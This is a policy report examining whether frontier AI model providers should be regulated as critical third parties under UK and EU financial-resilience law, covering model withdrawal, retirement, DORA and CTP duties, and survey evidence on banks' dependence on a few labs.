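# Should providers of frontier AI models be regulated as critical third parties, and could they still withdraw an unsafe model?

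## Model access as a service, and what it means to withdraw a model

A critical third party (CTP) is a supplier that the UK Treasury has designated because its failure could threaten the financial system. Designation puts the supplier under the direct oversight of three regulators: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which looks after the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after consumers and markets. The first four designations took effect in July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more followed in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The EU has a parallel regime for critical ICT third-party providers and designated 19 technology firms under it in November 2025, according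 to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026).

No company is on the UK list because it develops AI models. Google is listed for its cloud business, and Anthropic and OpenAI are not listed. Yet financial firms have begun to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They buy access from a handful of model providers (also called labs), the companies that develop the models. Unlike a cloud company, which has little reason to switch off a service that works, a model provider may have to switch off a working model because it has found that the model is dangerous or because a government has ordered it to.

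### How a bank reaches a model

When a bank uses a frontier model, the model usually runs on computers operated by the provider or a cloud company, and the bank has no copy of it. The bank's software sends requests to the model through an API, an interface between the two sets of computers. To classify a suspicious payment, for example, the software sends the payment details, instructions and the name of the model to use. The model returns an answer, and the software acts on it.

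The name in the request picks out a model version, one fixed release that customers can build on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, has an identifier that ends in a date, 20251101. A bank that has tested its instructions against one version has good reason to stay on it, since another version may answer the same request differently. But the bank can stay only for as long as somebody keeps that version running. Once a version has gone, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* makes plain, requests to it fail and the customer's software receives an error code. With a database program on its own servers, the bank could carry on with the old release for years. With a model behind an API, every customer shares the same hosted service, so one decision by the provider reaches all of them at once. (Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the exception: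 a bank can run its own copy, and the developer cannot recall it.)

A bank can also buy the same model through a cloud company that resells it, which makes it less obvious who can withdraw it. Anthropic operates some of the services that offer its models in other companies' clouds, including the one on Microsoft Foundry. Amazon operates its own model marketplace, Bedrock, and sets its own retirement dates there. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Amazon gives six months' notice before retiring most models on Bedrock and 45 days' notice for the rest, then removes the model from all its regions.

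Buying through a reseller gives the bank little protection if the provider wants to withdraw a model. Amazon's terms for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, adopt OpenAI's notice periods and its exceptions for safety and compliance. Databricks, a data company that also resells models, warns customers that its partners may retire models on a shorter timeline than its own published transition period. Resellers may also withdraw a model for their own reasons. Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" at shortened notice if it finds compliance or security problems in a model. Buying through a cloud company therefore adds a second company that can end the bank's access.

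A model can also change while the service appears to run as before. When Microsoft retires a version, it moves customers on its standard plans to a replacement by default. At the end of March 2026 it moved users of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1 this way. A customer can refuse the automatic upgrade, but then its deployment stops working on the retirement date.

### From tighter filters to a full shutdown

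A provider that becomes worried about a model can take several steps, most of them much less drastic than switching it off.

The mildest option is to tighten the filters, the software that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. The model version stays the same and most customers notice nothing, but tighter filters also block more legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that many users had complained that the company's safeguards, which cover cybersecurity among other things, were too broad. A fraud team could have the same problem, because a fraud alert may well quote a phishing message or describe a scam in detail.

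A provider can also let the strong model answer ordinary requests and send the risky-looking ones to a weaker model. This can be harder for a bank to spot than a refusal, since its monitoring software will typically count errors and delays, and rerouting causes neither. Some of the answers will be worse, and the bank will find out only if the provider tells it or if it keeps checking the results.

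The next option is to limit who may use the model. A provider can do this by type of customer. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which OpenAI opened only to approved defenders, people who look for security weaknesses with permission. A provider can also limit access by country or nationality, but then it has to know who its users are. The US order of June 2026 concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by disabling two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everybody. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Without such controls, a provider that receives a similar order may have to suspend the model for everyone.

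The fourth step is suspending one version. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a customer could in principle switch its software to one of them under the same contract. The last step is suspending the whole service, which would force the bank to find another provider. A provider might need to do this if attackers had broken into its systems, or if a government order covered everything it sells.

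This order, from mild to strong, reflects how much of the service the provider closes, but the disruption to any one bank can follow a quite different order. A filter that blocks half of a bank's fraud alerts will disrupt it more than the suspension of a version it never used.

### Withdrawal, restriction and retirement

In this report, restriction means keeping a model available while narrowing who may use it or what it will do. It includes filters, rerouting to a weaker model, and limits on customers or countries. Withdrawal means ending access to a model version at short notice because the provider or a government judges it unsafe, or because a government orders the withdrawal. Retirement means the planned removal of an old version after a published notice period.

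The line between the first two depends a little on whether one takes the provider's view or the customer's. If a US provider confines a model to customers in the United States, it has restricted the model, but a bank in London that was using it has lost access to it.

Providers routinely retire models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. It announced the end of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August. Microsoft schedules generally available models to retire 18 months after launch. A bank that builds on frontier models therefore has to replace its model every year or two anyway. This is useful practice for a withdrawal, but a retirement differs greatly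 because the bank has weeks or months to test the replacement first.

OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", in which case it promises as much notice as is reasonably possible. A retirement under this exception becomes a withdrawal, with no fixed notice period. Anthropic lists no such exception to its 60-day notice period, but in June it disabled the two models the day the order arrived.

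A retirement also differs from a safety withdrawal in that it often allows some continued access. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to API customers on request. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, and Amazon allows for private arrangements between customer and provider. A bank that is behind on its migration can sometimes use such arrangements to keep a model for longer. It can hardly count on them after a safety withdrawal, because the provider wants to end use of the model.

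Notice periods also affect which models a bank can keep as a fallback for when its main model is unavailable. On Bedrock, new customers cannot start using a model once its notice period has begun, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without use. A bank could therefore lose an older fallback model by leaving it idle.

### Operational resilience, from the bank to its suppliers

In financial regulation, operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep vital services running through disruption, or to restore them in time. The FCA describes it as the ability to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruption. Regulators assume that disruptions will happen and ask firms to work out beforehand which ones would do serious harm.

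A firm first identifies its important business services, the regulators' term for services whose loss could cause intolerable harm, for example by leaving people unable to reach their accounts or pay their bills. For each one, it sets an impact tolerance, the longest disruption it will allow. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* ties this limit to the first point at which disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or put market integrity at risk. The firm then tests whether it can stay within the limit. Banks, insurers and the other firms under these rules had to be able to do so by 31 March 2025.

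The tolerance applies to the service, not to the technology behind it. If a bank loses its model, it stays within its tolerance for as long as its staff can keep up with the fraud alerts by hand. A bank that cut its fraud team because the model did the work may not have enough staff to do this.

Firms also need an exit plan for each important supplier, including for a "stressed exit", when the supplier stops suddenly. *Banking on resilience*, by the trade body techUK, explains that firms must prepare and test these plans in advance. The PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* suggests escrow as one measure, in which an independent party holds a copy of the supplier's technology so that the customer can keep using it for a while after the contract ends. Escrow works well for ordinary software whose maker has gone bankrupt, but if a provider withdrew a model because it was unsafe,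 escrow would mean that the bank kept running the unsafe model.

For a long time regulators dealt with such risks only through the banks, telling them what to demand of their suppliers and holding them to account. This approach is weak against concentration risk, the danger that arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) reports that over 65% of UK firms used the same four cloud providers for infrastructure as of 2020, and argues that no single firm can manage a risk of that kind. It adds that a supplier may have much more information and bargaining power than its customers, so a bank may be unable to get proper assurances even if it asks. Sensible exit plans can also fail when many banks use them at once. If a hundred banks all had to move to the same second supplier on the same afternoon, that supplier might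 not have the capacity.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, had followed this risk since 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. Parliament gave regulators the powers to do this in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. A cloud infrastructure failure in October 2025 reminded the sector of the risk when it disrupted numerous financial firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

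The resulting oversight is narrow. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not authorisation, that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to UK financial firms, and that those firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. The Treasury designates a whole company, but the regulators oversee only its systemic services, so Amazon's designation does not automatically bring the frontier models on Bedrock under oversight.

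### One bank and two questions

A hypothetical UK bank uses one provider's frontier model, through the provider's API, to sort fraud alerts that arrive around the clock. The model separates the alerts the bank can dismiss from those that call for a hold on the payment and those that need a human investigator. The bank counts fraud handling among its vital services and has set an impact tolerance of 24 hours for it. If the provider retires the model with 60 days' notice, the bank has those 60 days to prepare, but if the provider withdraws it without notice, the bank has only 24 hours to get fraud handling working some other way.

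One bank in difficulty does not threaten the financial system, so whether designation fits the company that supplies this model depends on how many firms rely on the same few models for vital services and how quickly they could replace one. While the CTP regime was still a proposal, the FCA said that AI providers could come within it if they became critical to the sector and the Treasury designated them (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that UK officials sharpened their warnings about AI after the June suspension.

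Designation as a critical third party might hinder the withdrawal of an unsafe model. A deliberate safety shutdown disrupts a bank much as an accidental outage does, and regulators who oversee a supplier's resilience want fewer of both. A provider that expects trouble from them over every interruption may wait too long to switch off a dangerous model, or tighten a filter when it should suspend that version of the model. But oversight might also make withdrawal easier, because a provider would have less reason to hesitate if regulators made sure that banks had tested fallbacks.

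## What UK and EU law requires of a critical supplier

The UK regime does not forbid a critical third party from ending a service, but the regulators could order it to continue, and their rules on testing and incidents encourage uninterrupted service. In the EU, the strongest duty to continue service is in the contract between a bank and its supplier, and it applies whether or not the authorities have designated the supplier as critical. An AI lab that sells to EU banks may therefore have already promised to keep serving them for some time after the contract ends.

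### The UK test for designation

*Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 18* (2023) added a chapter on critical third parties to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000). The chapter came into force on 29 August 2023. Under section 312L, the Treasury may designate a supplier as critical only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury may consider one service alone or several together. The firms include banks, insurers, payment companies, clearing houses and stock exchanges.

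In forming its opinion, the Treasury must consider how much the services matter to activities essential to the UK economy or its financial system, and the number and type of firms that buy them. The Act sets no threshold for either, so the decision is largely a matter of judgement. It does not require the Treasury to consider how easily the firms could replace the supplier, though the Treasury may do so, and the regulators treat this as relevant to systemic risk.

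The test isn't limited to particular industries, so an AI lab is eligible in principle if enough firms depend on it for vital services. The regulators evidently considered this possibility. In November 2024 the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published a joint supervisory statement, SS6/24, on how they expect suppliers to comply. It gives the example of several firms relying on one AI model from the same critical third party, to show how a weakness shared by many firms can endanger the whole system. If the model's performance drifted, many firms could be affected at once. In this example the model keeps running but gets worse, so withdrawing it might be the remedy.

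HM Treasury takes around six months to designate a supplier after the regulators recommend it. The Treasury writes to the company, usually gives it three months to make its case in writing, and aims to decide within another three months. The regulations that put the decision into effect don't need a debate or vote in Parliament. The Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, and it can remove a company from the list as markets change.

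Six months is a long time in the life of a frontier model, but the Treasury designates a legal entity, so a designation would outlast any one model version. In its decision letter, the Treasury also indicates which of the company's services it considers material, and the regulators review those services periodically. The entity can be quite a small part of a group. For instance, the Treasury designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, not Google as a whole. The regulators can still demand information from other companies in the group.

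### The EU criteria

The EU's law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, publishes in full. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, designate suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) together. Under Article 31 they must base the decision on all of these criteria:

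- how badly a large operational failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of its financial customers and the value of their assets
- how important those customers are, including how many of them the authorities class as systemically important
- how far the customers rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether they buy from it directly or through a subcontractor
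- how hard the supplier is to replace, either because there are few real alternatives or because moving data and workloads elsewhere would be slow, costly or risky

Some of the EU law's wording fits AI labs rather well. A bank that uses a model through a cloud company's marketplace still counts towards the lab's total, and the law lists proprietary technology as one reason for a lack of alternatives. If a supplier belongs to a group, the authorities must assess it on the whole group's services, whereas the UK focuses on one entity.

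A supplier can also apply for its own designation under Article 31, and the authority must decide within six months. A lab might do this to reassure bank customers, though it would be costly. Once the authorities have designated a supplier from outside the EU, financial firms may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. A US lab that declined to do so would lose its EU financial customers, so designation could itself cause the loss of service that the regime exists to prevent. Instead of a subsidiary, the UK regulators require an address in the UK where they can serve documents.

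### Who is on the lists

On 17 November 2026 the Treasury added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 to the four cloud companies that had been on the UK list since 13 July. According to Wraight, the Treasury expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no maximum. The additions extended the regime well beyond cloud computing. For example, BlackRock supplies the investment platform Aladdin, and Form3 processes payments. A model provider would be a new kind of supplier on the list, but not much more unusual than the November additions.

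The 19 suppliers on the EU list include the same four cloud groups, several telecoms operators and some IT consultancies. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year. Neither list includes a stand-alone AI lab.

The UK regime may still reach labs through their resellers. The binding rules, in the PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties*, call a subcontractor that is essential to a systemic service a "key nth-party provider". A designated company must take reasonable steps to ensure that such subcontractors know about its duties, cooperate with it in meeting them and give the regulators access to relevant information. If the regulators treated Amazon's Bedrock as a systemic service, the labs whose models it carries could well count as key providers. Amazon, rather than the labs, would be answerable to the regulators, and it would have to secure the labs' cooperation by contract.

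### The duties of a designated supplier in the UK

The three UK regulators each have their own rules, which are the same in substance, and the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) collects them. SS6/24 adds guidance, in which "must" marks a binding rule and "should" marks how the regulators expect a company to comply. The difference matters for withdrawal because some of the most demanding passages use "should".

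Most of the rules cover only a supplier's systemic services, meaning services that it provides to financial firms and whose failure could threaten the financial system. One rule covers all of the supplier's services to financial firms. It requires the supplier to be open and cooperative with the regulators and to tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know. The regime does not cover services to other customers, so a lab designated because banks use its API would have no duties under it towards the hospitals and software companies that also use the API.

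In practice, this line is hard to draw around a hosted model. Banks and hospitals may use the same model version on the same servers, and the regulators expect a supplier to treat anything that could reasonably affect the resilience of a systemic service as within scope. A lab's duties to banks could therefore affect how it manages the model for all its customers.

Some of the requirements are ordinary good management. The supplier must appoint a contact whom the regulators should be able to reach outside office hours during an incident. It must manage the risks to its service, including those in its supply chain, which for many labs would mean the cloud companies that run their models. Within 12 months of designation it must map the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service, and SS6/24 gives AI models as an example of such technology. The regulators set no capital or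 liquidity requirements, but a supplier should be able to show on request that it is financially viable.

The rule on change management could affect a lab every week. Before making any change to a systemic service, a supplier must appropriately assess the risks, test and approve the change, and keep a record. The regulators also expect it to warn customers, plan how to respond if the change goes wrong, including by reversing it if necessary, and avoid timetables that encourage rushed decisions. The rule could cover a new safety filter as well as a move to new servers. The PRA Rulebook has no separate procedure for emergencies. The word "appropriately" leaves some room for a quick assessment when the danger is urgent, but a lab would depend on the regulators reading it that way.

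A supplier must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service, with at least one measure based on time. This resembles a bank's impact tolerance, but the supplier chooses it, so the two figures can differ. The hypothetical bank with a 24-hour tolerance for fraud handling might find that its model provider has set a limit of three days. The supplier has to tell its customers the figure, so the bank would at least know about the gap. The regulators also want suppliers to ask firms beforehand how quickly they need services back.

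The supplier then tests whether it could stay within its limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. It should do this at least once a year, starting within 12 months of designation. To judge whether a scenario is plausible, the supplier should ask whether it is consistent with past events or a reasonable extrapolation from them. The sudden loss of a frontier model has easily met this standard since Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026.

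A supplier does not have to pass every scenario. It must send the regulators a self-assessment within three months of designation and then every year, and under SS6/24 it should specify any scenario in which it could not keep within its limit. The self-assessment seems the most natural place in the existing rules for a lab to state that it would switch off a dangerous model, and that the service would then stay down for longer than the limit allows. Customers receive the annual version with sensitive parts redacted.

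The supplier must also run an exercise with a sample of its customers to practise its incident plans, first within 12 months and then at least every two years. Banks can decline, although the regulators think taking part is in the banks' interest.

An incident is any event, accidental or deliberate, that seriously disrupts a systemic service. Disruption includes outages, worse quality and failure to perform as intended. If a lab rerouted a bank's requests to a weaker model, that could therefore count as an incident, provided the effect was serious.

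After an incident, the supplier must report to the regulators and the affected firms as soon as is practicable. There is no fixed deadline in hours for this first report, and if timeliness and detail conflict, the supplier should put timeliness first. The report must describe the cause, if known, what the supplier has done so far and how long it expects recovery to take. The supplier must then send updates when the situation changes significantly, and a final report, normally within 30 working days of the end of the incident.

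A supplier must tell the regulators immediately about anything that could seriously harm its ability to deliver a systemic service, such as a lawsuit or an investigation by another authority. The regulators also expect it to tell them about the discontinuation of a service, planned or unplanned. Neither duty sets a minimum notice period.

### Ending a service

In the UK, the FCA Handbook's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8* and the PRA's identically worded rule require a supplier to have appropriate measures in place for ending any systemic service, whatever the reason. These must include arrangements for an effective, orderly and timely end to the service and, where relevant, its transfer to the customer or someone else. The supplier must also make sure customers can get back their data and other assets, where applicable in a format they can easily use.

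The regulators give several examples of why a service might end: a change of ownership, a reorganisation, insolvency, an incident the supplier cannot recover from, and legal, political or regulatory issues. The last category includes sanctions, court rulings and enforcement action, so a government order to suspend a model fits that category well. A lab's own finding that a model is dangerous is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended and the rule applies to termination for any reason.

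In SS6/24, the regulators expect the supplier to plan for the end of each systemic service and share those plans with customers, who can use them in their own exit plans. After the service ends, the supplier should give reasonable support for an appropriate transitional period, for example by not obstructing customers that move to a competitor.

None of this obliges a supplier to keep a service running or to give a set period of notice, and support after termination is different from continued supply. Under one passage of the guidance, however, a supplier's self-assessment should include evidence that it can keep delivering its systemic services through a termination and the transition that follows. That is a sensible request of a cloud company winding down a product, but a lab that has just decided a model is too dangerous to run could not provide such evidence for that model. It might be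 able to do so for the service as a whole if it had a fallback model ready. The rules prevail where the guidance conflicts with them, but a supervisor could still press a company on this passage.

The regulators do not expect a supplier to hand over its intellectual property, or let others use it, except as needed for an orderly exit. A lab would therefore not normally have to give a bank a copy of its model. A bank could argue that an orderly exit requires temporary use of the old model, but this argument would be weak if the lab had withdrawn the model for safety reasons.

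In the EU, Article 28 of DORA makes the bank responsible for preparing to leave a supplier. A bank needs an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function, covering the supplier's failure, worsening quality and the end of the contract. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming the service to its clients. It must identify alternative solutions, write plans for moving to them and test those plans sufficiently. Before signing a contract, it must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

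Article 30 requires every contract for ICT services to include termination rights with minimum notice periods and a commitment from the supplier to help when an incident affects its service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for a "mandatory adequate transition period". During this period the supplier continues to provide the service, so that the bank has time to move to another supplier or bring the work in-house.

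This is the strongest continuity duty in either regime because it requires the supplier to keep supplying. The UK rule only requires the supplier to prepare for the service ending and to support its customers afterwards. The EU duty also applies to every supplier of such services, designated or not. DORA defines ICT services broadly enough that access to a hosted model very probably counts, so an EU bank that uses a lab's API for fraud handling should already have this clause in its contract.

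It is less clear how much the clause would restrain a lab. DORA sets no length for the transition period and requires only that it suit the complexity of the service. Article 30 contains no exception for a supplier that considers its own service unsafe. But the duty concerns exit from a contract, and a lab that withdraws one model version while offering others may not be ending the contract. That would depend largely on whether the contract describes the service as access to a named version or to the lab's models in general. If a lab broke the clause, the bank would have to enforce it under the contract, since DORA provides no penalty payment for the breach.

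The table sets out whom each of the main duties binds and how much of the supplier's business it covers.

| Duty | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK: openness with regulators | Designated supplier | All its services to financial firms |
| UK: risk, change, testing and incident rules | Designated supplier | Its systemic services |
| UK: preparing for termination | Designated supplier | Its systemic services |
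| UK: impact tolerances and exit plans | Bank | The bank's own vital services and important suppliers, designated or not |
| EU: exit strategy (Article 28) | Bank | ICT services for critical or important functions, from any supplier |
| EU: transition period (Article 30) | Bank must obtain it; supplier must honour it under the contract | ICT services for critical or important functions, from any supplier |
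| EU: cooperation with the overseer (Articles 35 to 39) | Designated supplier | Mainly ICT services for critical or important functions; others where necessary |
| EU: response to recommendations (Article 42) | Designated supplier, which must reply but need not comply | ICT services to financial firms |

### Orders and penalties

The UK regulators' most far-reaching power is the power of direction in section 312N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. It allows a regulator to order a designated supplier to do, or not do, anything if this seems necessary or expedient for one of the regulator's objectives. The regulator must give the order in writing, with reasons, and can make it take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary. The supplier can put its case to the regulator and take the matter to a tribunal.

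The FCA describes its oversight as limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms, but section 312N contains no such limit. A regulator could use it to order a lab to keep a model available to banks for another week, or to switch the model off. If the order is meant to reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the financial system, the supplier is immune from damages for obeying, unless it acts in bad faith or in breach of human rights law. This immunity could help a lab that wanted to withdraw a model but feared claims from its customers, if a regulator were willing to issue the order.

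Regulators can also demand documents, commission independent reports, open investigations and, with a warrant, enter premises. If a supplier breaks a rule, a regulator can publish a statement about the breach. It can also ban the supplier from making new contracts with financial firms, attach conditions to the services it provides them or stop those services altogether. The chapter gives regulators no power to fine a designated supplier. A bank cannot sue for damages merely because a supplier broke one of the regulators' rules, but it may have a claim under its contract.

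The ban is hard to use against a critical supplier. A regulator may impose it only if it is satisfied that doing so will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, but the Treasury designated the company because losing its services could pose such a threat. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by banning only new contracts or only certain services. A ban would make even less sense against a lab that had withdrawn a model too abruptly, because it would take more of the lab's services away from the banks.

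DORA does provide for financial penalties, but for a narrow set of breaches. Each designated supplier has a Lead Overseer, which is one of the three European authorities. The overseer can demand information, investigate and inspect, ask for reports on what the supplier has done about earlier recommendations, and issue new ones. Under Article 35 it must impose a periodic penalty payment if, after at least 30 days, a supplier has not complied with:

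- a binding demand for information
- an investigation or inspection
- a request for a follow-up report on recommendations

The penalty can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it would face at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months, which is about half a percent of its annual turnover. The payments are meant to compel cooperation, and are not triggered by an outage, an abrupt withdrawal or a refusal to follow a recommendation.

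The overseer's recommendations can nonetheless deal directly with withdrawal. They may cover the terms on which a supplier serves financial firms, if the overseer considers those terms relevant to preventing a single point of failure. The overseer could presumably recommend, for instance, that a lab give banks longer notice before switching off a model version. It would first have to give the lab 30 days to show how the recommendation would affect customers outside finance.

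The supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why not. Under Article 42, the overseer must normally name the supplier publicly if it doesn't reply or if its explanation is insufficient. National supervisors also tell banks that use the supplier about the risks the overseer has identified, and the banks must take them into account. As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk, or to end their contracts. When deciding, they must consider whether leaving the supplier would endanger the banks' operations.

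## How far financial firms depend on a few model providers

UK financial firms now buy in more than half of the AI systems they consider most important. Many of those systems come from data companies, software vendors and cloud companies, so the figure is only weak evidence of dependence on frontier labs. The Treasury's decision on whether to designate a lab as a critical third party would depend on how many firms rely on its models for vital services, and on what would happen to those services if the lab switched a model off. The evidence on both points is patchy and probably doesn't justify designating a lab yet, but dependence is growing fast enough that this could change within a year or two.

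### What firms told the regulators

The main source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026, the fourth of the surveys it runs with the FCA every two years. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

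The table gives the figures most relevant to dependence. The 2026 figures come from DIGIT and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). A "third-party" system comes from an outside supplier, and a "high-materiality" system is one that the firm itself rates as highly important.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
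| Third-party systems, as a share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems, as a share of all AI systems | – | 16% | about 7% |
| Third-party systems, as a share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest cloud providers, as a share of reported cloud links | – | 73% | 79% |

The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed from one survey to the next, so the trends are rough.

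The third-party share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53%, but high-materiality systems fell from 16% to 7% of all systems. Third-party systems of high materiality therefore fell from about 5.6% of all systems in 2024 (35% of 16%) to about 3.7% in 2026 (53% of 7%). But firms reported far more systems in 2026, and the number of high-materiality ones rose. Because the third-party share of these was also about one and a half times as large as in 2024, the number of third-party systems among them must have grown by at least half.

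The same figures imply that a third-party system is about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to have a high rating. Firms may buy from specialists in the areas where mistakes are expensive, or they may give higher ratings to systems they can't inspect. Either way, outside suppliers matter more to firms than the overall share of 39% suggests.

It is much harder to tell how many of these suppliers are frontier labs. A credit-scoring product from a data company counts as third-party AI even if it uses no frontier model. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images and is the labs' main business, made up 56% of all reported systems in 2026. But third-party systems of high materiality are less than 4% of the total, so anywhere from none to all of them could be generative.

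The survey has more detail on what firms use AI for. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems, and no other area for more than 11%. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Only 16% of firms in the full survey used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

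If a lab withdrew a popular model tomorrow, most of these firms would therefore lose coding assistants and office tools first. Software projects would slip and staff would be annoyed, but customers could still reach their accounts and make payments.

A firm can depend heavily on a system that has very little autonomy, so the survey, which measures how much autonomy agents have, does not show that firms could easily do without their models. In the survey, 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy, while 80% used agents to support human decisions. The hypothetical bank that uses a model to sort its fraud alerts could be among the 80% and still be in trouble without the model, even if an investigator approved every blocked payment.

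AI use is also uneven. Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users reported 43% of all systems. Percentages of all systems therefore reflect these few firms more than the sector as a whole. If the ten include the largest banks, withdrawing a model could do serious damage even though it would barely affect the typical firm. If they are mid-sized firms that count every small tool as a system, the percentages overstate the danger.

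Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. This would matter if a model were withdrawn, because a firm that never understood how the old system reached its answers would find it hard to tell whether a replacement works properly.

Forty percent of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern at present, and 63% expected it to be one over the next one to three years.

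### Cloud shares and model shares

The 79% figure for the three largest providers covers cloud and computing power, so it cannot be used to estimate the labs' market share. It is also based on a count of relationships between firms and suppliers, regardless of how much work each supplier does. A bank that ran its payments on one cloud and a small test project on another would presumably add one relationship to each provider's count.

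The Bank of England's earlier *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the top three providers supplied 44% of the models that firms reported, an average of about 15% each. The equivalent top-three shares were 73% for cloud services and 33% for data. The supply of models in 2024 was therefore much less concentrated than the cloud market, which the Treasury has since brought under oversight.

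That figure is out of date, though. In 2024, foundation models, the broad class of large general-purpose models that includes frontier models, made up only 17% of AI use cases at these firms. Most of the models behind the 44% were probably older, more specialised kinds of machine learning, which many companies sell. Frontier models come from a handful of labs, so the leading suppliers' share may well have risen as firms moved to generative AI. But a firm can use several labs at once, which would make it less dependent on each of them, even if every firm named the same three.

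A provider's market share is also the wrong measure of exposure to a withdrawal, because a lab can withdraw one model version and keep the rest running. Exposure depends on how many firms run vital services on the same version. Banks that stay on an older, thoroughly tested version may be less exposed to the withdrawal of a lab's newest model than the lab's market share implies, but they would be more exposed if a lab found a flaw in an old version that many of them used.

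### Evidence from outside the UK

International work reaches similar conclusions about the risk but gives less detail on the labs. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a survey of financial institutions and the authorities that supervise them. It names dependence on third parties as a systemic risk and describes AI as becoming a structural part of global finance.

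The foreword to the European Central Bank's (ECB's) *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to operational risk for companies and public authorities. A special feature in the same review, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), focuses on finance. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and that a shared technology can expose them to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks.

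Regulators could miss firms' shared dependence on a model if they examined one financial activity at a time. Suppose one bank uses a lab's model to score loan applications, another uses it to sort fraud alerts and an asset manager uses it to monitor portfolios. A regulator that studied lending, fraud and investment separately would find one user in each area and no cause for concern. But if the lab withdrew the model, all three firms would lose it at the same time.

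The EU should eventually have better data than any survey, because DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts with ICT suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, firms also report how easily they could replace the supplier and what would happen if the service stopped, which is what regulators need to know about labs. The European authorities used the registers to choose the 19 suppliers that they designated in November 2025, but firms had submitted them that spring. The list therefore includes no stand-alone labs because of how firms used AI in early 2025, and this market changes quickly.

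### What the surveys miss

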